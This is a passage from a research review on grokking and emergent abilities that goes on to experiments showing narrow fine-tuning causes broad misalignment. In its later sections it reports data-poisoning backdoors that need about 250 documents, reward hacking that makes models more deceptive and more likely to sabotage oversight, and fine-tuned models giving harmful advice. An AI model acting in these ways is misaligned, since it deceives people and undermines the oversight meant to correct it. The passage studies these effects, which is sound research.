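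Varma and colleagues still expect the ideas of circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to apply to larger models. For example, some networks use induction heads to copy answers from the prompt, but later in training they rely on answers stored in the weights instead. This switch doesn't happen when the network is trained with weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay preserves the heads because copying from the prompt is a general procedure, which is efficient when the dataset is large. They didn't test this hypothesis, and the result it explains is from other researchers.

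The theory may therefore carry over in outline. But it was convincing in modular addition because it correctly predicted ungrokking, and without a clear measure of efficiency, it is hard to say what the corresponding prediction would be for a language model.

### All-or-nothing scores

A sudden improvement can also come from the way researchers keep score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small language models and seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

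accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, steady improvement on single tokens looks like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A researcher who looked only at the middle column would see almost no change as the model went from five wrong tokens to two, then a sharp rise as it went from two to half a token.

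Errors on neighboring tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula fits the general pattern. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they counted roughly how many tokens were wrong in the same outputs. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

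The argument that scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden explains less about grokking. An answer in modular addition is a single token, so there is no long string to get right. Test loss, which has no threshold, also fell late in Nanda and colleagues' network, so the delay is real in that network. It is less clear that the improvement in grokking is sudden. In Power and colleagues' division run, test accuracy improved over about nine tenths of the training time, which looks abrupt on a graph only if the time axis is logarithmic. In Levi and colleagues' linear model, the threshold for a correct answer creates the whole effect.

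Researchers still disagree about whether jumps in language models are just an effect of measurement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates training checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the probability of the right answer and another score without a threshold. Whichever score was used, performance improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats this as support for the view that measurement alone doesn't explain the jumps. It makes sense to check a score without a threshold in each case.

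### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Li and colleagues looked for grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it has many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each input. They examined ten checkpoints from a single training run and counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on math, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge.

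They report "local" grokking and write that grokking across the whole training set "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them, grouped test questions by when the model's answers became consistently right, and paired groups with similar content. In these pairs, test accuracy rose after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. After the loss leveled off, the model also routed different texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts, and benchmark scores rose at the same time.

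This resembles grokking but doesn't meet the original definition. A lag between fitting web pages about mathematics and solving benchmark problems might only mean that the problems are harder. The sorting is also a problem, because questions chosen because the model starts answering them reliably at a certain stage will show a jump at that stage. In single-pass training, low loss also isn't the same as memorization. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it, which would already be generalization in Power and colleagues' terms.

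*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adds that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the improvement. Its own experiment comes closer to separating training examples from test examples. The researchers trained small language models, with 35 to 130 million weights, for 2,000 updates on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the critical phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

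Six types of grammatical contrast suited the test. In five of them, the model reached 80% accuracy on pairs with a phrase from the training text 100 to 900 updates before it reached 80% on the other pairs. Random splits of the same pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a long lag. In most cases, the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, a score without a threshold, improved over the same period as accuracy.

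Muckatira and colleagues call this an analogue of grokking. "Analogue" seems the right word, because the model hadn't fitted one set of examples perfectly while failing on the other, and it had met the grammatical rule in many other sentences. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model may learn grammar sooner for common words whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The random divisions don't control for this. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 updates, even if that was after the model had learned to get it right.

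Li and colleagues observed an existing training run, and Muckatira and colleagues sorted test examples by what the text happened to contain, so neither group changed the training data. Deleting half of the matching phrases at random and retraining would turn the second study into a data intervention, and models of this size take little enough compute to make that practical.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

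Reports of grokking in reinforcement learning look more dramatic. In this method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-weight language model to write programs in a language they had adapted from an old puzzle game. In one family of problems, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colors. At the start of training, the model failed every problem in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

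Rewarding only perfect programs taught the model nothing, since it never produced one. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were perfect, and then the rate jumped to nearly 100%.

During the plateau, the model was still failing on its training problems, whereas a grokking model has already mastered them and fails only to generalize. The curve looks like grokking, but this is delayed learning, with no memorizing circuit for a general one to replace. The repeated-data objection doesn't apply, though, because there were only 742 training problems and each update used 48 of them, so the model went through the set about 29 times during the plateau.

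Sun and colleagues also changed the data, replacing the warm-up with training on easy problem families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. One intermediate family involved matching color patterns, and the other reading colors as binary digits and comparing the numbers. Existing models found the two about equally hard. The model mastered the target family almost completely after training on pattern matching, but its success rate stayed low after training on number comparison.

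So the choice of earlier training problems affected whether the model learned the skill in the time available. Sun and colleagues think pattern matching helped because it is structurally similar to finding a sequence. That is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways, and success rates don't show what the model carried over from one to the other.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, have a theory of where such plateaus come from, and it contains the same formula as the argument about all-or-nothing scores. Suppose a problem takes L steps and the model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. In their simplified model, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to

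Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is how much more probable the right next step is than an unrelated wrong one. If Δ is 0.8, the signal from a 35-step problem is about 800 times weaker than the signal from a five-step problem. If Δ is 0.95, it is only about five times weaker. Training on short problems raises Δ, and eventually the long problems begin to contribute.

Here the all-or-nothing score is part of the training, so the model learns almost nothing from long problems until it is good at single steps. The plateau is therefore more than a measurement artifact. But the factor 1 − Δ means that short problems stop contributing once the model has mastered them. If the long problems are still too hard by then, progress almost stops.

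This suggests a test that changes only the mix of problems. Huang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to multiply numbers of equal length. One mix contained every length from three to nine digits, and the other contained only three, six and nine. The model learned one length after another when trained on every length, and made some progress even on nine digits. When trained on only three lengths, it plateaued for a long time before the next length, and its accuracy on nine digits was still zero after 1,000 updates.

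The full range worked better than the mix with gaps, even though it contained fewer of the hardest problems. Nine-digit multiplication made up a seventh of the full range and a third of the mix with gaps, so the number of nine-digit examples can't explain the difference. A similar test on a model with 4 billion weights is harder to interpret, because the mix with larger gaps also contained longer numbers. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the plateau was in performance on the training task, so this isn't grokking in the original sense either. With more updates, the model trained on the mix with gaps might have caught up, in which case the gaps would have delayed learning rather than prevented it.

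### Changing the data in larger models

The multiplication experiment uses the same method as the grokking experiments, but its result would be just as interesting if grokking were a misleading analogy for large models. The same is true of the induction-head experiments, in which researchers changed the repetition in the training text or stopped rewarding copying. Researchers can still change a training set and compare the results when learning has no long delays, training makes a single pass through the data, and the model contains many circuits.

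Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this with far more seeds than is usual for language models. They took a pretrained model with half a billion weights, randomized the weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

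| Share of multiple-choice questions | Accuracy over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 10% | Near zero in some runs, 25% or more in others |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the runs near zero hadn't learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs formed two separate groups even when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so a threshold in the score can't have created the split. They think a single model can make a real jump while the chance of that jump changes gradually with the data or model size. Encouragingly, although their language model does not grok, this matches what Ootani found in a tiny arithmetic network, where more examples raised the share of seeds that generalized.

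Raising the share of multiple-choice questions also increased their number and reduced the share of news text, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Zhao and colleagues suppose that circuits for the answer format compete with those for ordinary text, but they infer this from the models' performance. In modular addition, researchers could examine the network's internals and find the cosines. Nobody has a comparable description of the circuit for answering multiple-choice questions, so an experiment like this can show that the data affects whether the model learns an ability, but not which procedure it learns.

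The other difficulty is that pretraining even a modest language model 80 times would be far too expensive for most researchers. Zhao and colleagues therefore randomized only the top of an existing model. All 80 runs inherited most of their weights from the same pretraining, so they probably vary less than independent models would. Most data experiments on larger models also have to start from a pretrained model, and their results depend on what that model had already learned. Similarly, the number of examples needed for modular addition depended on whether the network started from random weights or from a working circuit.

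## Data experiments on sudden misaligned behavior in language models

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it with different data and see when the harmful behavior appears. They have learned a good deal about which data causes it and something about the mechanism inside the model, but the evidence that the change is sudden is weaker.

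### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about the flaw. They first published the experiment in 2025. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

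To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o score answers to eight questions from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values. Coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers had chosen the eight questions because they drew interesting answers, so the sample was not neutral. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They also repeated the GPT-4o experiment with their own questions and found the same effect.

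Betley and colleagues compared this model with three controls:

- a model trained on secure code for the same kind of request
- a model trained to comply with harmful requests
- a model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes

None of the three became misaligned in a similar way.

The control with a stated purpose removes confounds that remain in the size experiments on modular addition, where coverage and repetition change along with the number of examples. Here, both models train for the same length of time on the same number of examples with the same code, so the difference in their behavior must come from the requests.

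The requests may differ in more than purpose, though. In the published review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee objects to the idea that the model perceives bad intent in the original data, and suggests that the educational requests might simply contain strong benign cues that override the generalization. Betley and colleagues replied that the effect also appears with many kinds of bad advice and that other researchers had found persona-like features inside the models. Their reply is evidence that the effect is general, but it doesn't show what the model picks up from the requests.

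Another possible, more mundane explanation is that models often write insecure code when asked, so training on examples of such requests changes them less. Comparing the models after their weights had moved equally far would help rule this out.

The control also gave a different result in a smaller model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on both datasets. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A finer measure did show the expected difference, as the first update on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers than the first update on the educational version. The difference was about 7% of the push the two updates shared. The stated purpose clearly matters in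 GPT-4o, but it may not matter as much in every model.

### Content and format

Training data can cause misalignment without containing anything harmful. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that a language model had written when instructed to be evil. They left the instructions out of the training set, leaving only the numbers, many of which had bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Sequences written without instructions, or with instructions to be helpful, had almost no effect.

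Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format more directly. They rewrote bad medical advice as code containing the same advice, and insecure code as advice about programming. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. Rewriting also changes the length and wording of the examples, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate format, but it shows that harmful content alone doesn't determine how much misalignment results.

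In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to the same questions. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. The comparison shows that bad answers don't explain the whole effect.

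### Is the change sudden?

Counting answers that score below 30 is an all-or-nothing measure, so it can make a gradual change look abrupt. Betley and colleagues therefore also measured probabilities throughout the fine-tuning of an open model with 32 billion weights, using five seeds. They gave the model the start of an answer, such as advice to consider hiring someone, and compared its probability of continuing with "therapist" to its probability of continuing with "hitman".

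The probability of misaligned choices changed quickly at first, whether the training code was secure or insecure. After about 40 updates, the two groups separated, and the probability rose steadily in the models trained on insecure code. On this measure, the data determined whether the models became misaligned, but the change was gradual. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models usually became more misaligned as their training loss fell, without a clear jump. None of the several learning schedules they tried gave much better alignment at the same or lower loss.

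Schreiber and Goldstein saw a sharper change. They trained models on secure and insecure code and compared the models' average alignment scores on a scale from 0 to 10. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights, the difference stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 updates and then grew quickly. An average score has no threshold, so the scoring objection is weaker here. But each update used 128 examples, so a change over even a few updates involves hundreds of them.

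Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that misalignment appears after the model has learned most of its task, and that developers can avoid it by stopping training early. In the runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had reached an average of 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work, because in their runs the model's coding skill kept improving after misalignment had begun. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups detect misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant, and a more sensitive measure might find misalignment sooner.

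The claim of a sudden change *inside* the model has held up less well. Turner and colleagues reported such a change in 2025, using a fine-tuning method that adds only a very simple adjustment to the existing weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it with risky financial advice. They tracked the direction in which the added weights moved, looking for sharp turns. One appeared around update 200, but misaligned answers didn't increase at the same time. Later rounds of training produced many such turns, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. Rao and colleagues only observed these turns, so even a perfect match with behavior would not have shown that one caused the other.

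A sudden change in a general measure of behavior might also be mostly a change in style and have little to do with misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior during fine-tuning and changed last, after style and persona.

Betley and colleagues noticed that emergent misalignment resembled grokking in that their models learned the narrow task before the broad behavior appeared. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes two tests of this resemblance. Removing weight decay had no visible effect on the probability of misaligned choices, and with more passes through the data, that probability leveled off instead of rising. The supplement concludes that emergent misalignment "behaves differently from grokking".

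The test with more passes is better evidence than the test that removed weight decay, because the original weight decay was so small that removing it could hardly have made a difference, whatever the mechanism. With weight decay set to 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.00001 that Rao and colleagues used in some of their runs, a weight would shrink by about 0.003% over 300 updates. In most of Power and colleagues' runs, weight decay shrank a weight by 0.1% at every update.

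### Number or share

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. The mix affected whether the model became misaligned, but as with corrupted labels, every added bad answer also replaced a good one, so the cause could be either the additional bad answers or the loss of good ones.

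Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text. They studied a different behavior, a backdoor, which is a hidden response that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three seeds for each setting. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

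Model size and the amount of clean text rose together in this comparison, but Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor was about equally strong in each case. They measured its strength by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold. This is one of the clearest results on data and behavior in language models, although it doesn't identify the circuit behind the backdoor.

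Whether a model learns a backdoor depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. In a second experiment, the model needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor.

The result may not carry over to emergent misalignment. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it should do little to remove the hidden response. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, good and bad answers respond to similar requests and push the model in opposite directions, so the share of bad answers could easily matter. An experiment could test this by keeping 1,500 insecure answers in every training set and varying only the number of secure ones.

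### A toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 that had become more active on average after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then tested the effect of strengthening each one.

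The feature with the strongest effect responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed such answers. These interventions test whether the mechanism causes the behavior, as deleting neurons does in modular addition.

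There is also decent evidence that the data affects the mechanism. Across the datasets tested, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. In the mixtures, the feature's activity increased substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. A developer who looked only at the models' answers would have missed this internal change.

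Nadaf went further by changing the mechanism during training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the 14-billion-weight model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. Only the description changed, so differences in the model's internal values reflected that description. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences before any fine-tuning on bad data, then removed or strengthened them.

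| Change to the model | Misaligned answers | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% | – |
| Directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4% | None |

These numbers are inconclusive because removing the directions also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the area it was trained on, with the score for that behavior falling from 0.902 to zero. The model may therefore never have learned the narrow lesson, leaving nothing to generalize. Random directions are also a weak control, because a model probably uses them much less than directions that distinguish one kind of speaker from another. Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the behavior no longer depended entirely on them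 by then or the removal was less effective.

### Strengthening or building

A network with random weights has no circuit for modular addition, so training must build one. Fine-tuning instead starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, including stories about villains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent such characters in pretraining, and that bad examples strengthen these representations because this lowers the training loss. The same representations affect answers to many other questions, so the behavior spreads.

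There is fairly good evidence that training causes broad misalignment by strengthening a mechanism the model already has. Both GPT-4o and Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers when researchers strengthened an existing mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on bad advice also caused broad misalignment. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so it seems unlikely that rewards could build a complex mechanism from nothing.

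Another possible explanation for the misalignment is that fine-tuning mainly wears away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned lost the most alignment, which they took as a sign of erosion. But a model with a higher starting score can also fall further. Erosion can't explain why Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, or why Betley and colleagues got it from a model that had only been pretrained.

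If fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms, the data might still determine which ones. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In one open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Two datasets can evidently produce harmful answers through different internal changes.

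Li and colleagues found that misalignment was strongest on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.73. Instructing a model to play an evil persona produced no such pattern, so they reject the idea that the misaligned model switches to an evil persona. This is a good argument against a complete switch, but a persona feature could still become active on some prompts more than others.

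Misalignment can also be quick to reverse, which fits the idea that fine-tuning changes the balance between existing mechanisms. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from 15.0% to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. However, Rao and colleagues found that answer length confounded their own version of this experiment. Forty safe answers seemed to realign the model and stop further risky advice from making it misaligned, but these answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, recovery looked much slower and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

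Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening individual ones produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. To find what in the pretraining data produced these features, they searched a million web documents for text connected with them and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories are a plausible origin, but as with training examples for induction heads, a high attribution score is only a prediction. Pretraining a model without such stories and checking whether the features still form would test it directly.

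### Learning to cheat

A model can also become misaligned through reward hacking, earning a reward without doing what the designers intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as a demonstration of emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning with reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a more limited effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. The toxic persona feature still became more active, as it did in the models trained on small amounts of bad data.

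Whether this counts as broad misalignment depends partly on the test, because a single overall rate can miss which kind of misalignment is present. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and finds that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviors. The increase in deception was especially consistent.

Reward hacking is also harder to study by changing the data. In the insecure-code experiments, researchers can keep every answer the same and change only the request. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so two models with different rewards soon train on different text. This doesn't confound a claim about the reward, because the reward affects behavior through those answers. But it is hard to tell which kinds of answers led to the result.

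### What a single run can't show

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each. Seven showed no significant misalignment with either seed. The table shows the other five, where a larger difference means more misalignment from insecure code.

| Model | Weights | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed | Last safe update, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
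| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | None needed; 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | None needed; 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | None needed; 32 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two models as consistently misaligned. This may make the effect look rarer than it is, because they count Qwen's difference of 1.02 but not Llama's nearly equal 0.99. Still, a developer who had trained one of the last three models with only the first seed would have found no significant problem. For Qwen3-235B, the seed affected when misalignment appeared, since the last safe checkpoint came at update 24 in one run and update 12 in the other.

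How rare misalignment is also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. They also found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. That benchmark doesn't measure variation across training runs, so some of the differences it shows between models may come from different random seeds.

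A result from one model may not predict what the same data will do to another. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attributes 33% of the variation in whether a harmful behavior emerged to the dataset, 19% to the model and 8% to the type of behavior. It assigns the remaining 40% to particular combinations of model and dataset, but this share is simply what the other sources leave unexplained, so it may also include random differences between runs.

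A single good outcome is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. Suppose a dataset makes a model misaligned in some share of runs, and a developer sees no misalignment in n runs. At 95% confidence, the highest share still compatible with this is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every independent training run gives the same result, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would give a different one is 95% after one run, 26% after ten, and 5% after 59. Some behaviors vary less than these bounds allow. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents reliably produced the backdoor across three seeds. But a developer with one run can't tell whether a behavior is this reliable.

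A developer can learn a lot about what one finished model's behavior depends on by strengthening or weakening its features. Showing that certain data produced those features takes at least one more training run without that data, and usually several runs with it and several without. For the largest models, developers can realistically repeat only the last stage of training that many times. These runs share the same pretraining, so they can't show which pretraining data produced a toxic persona that could be strengthened later.
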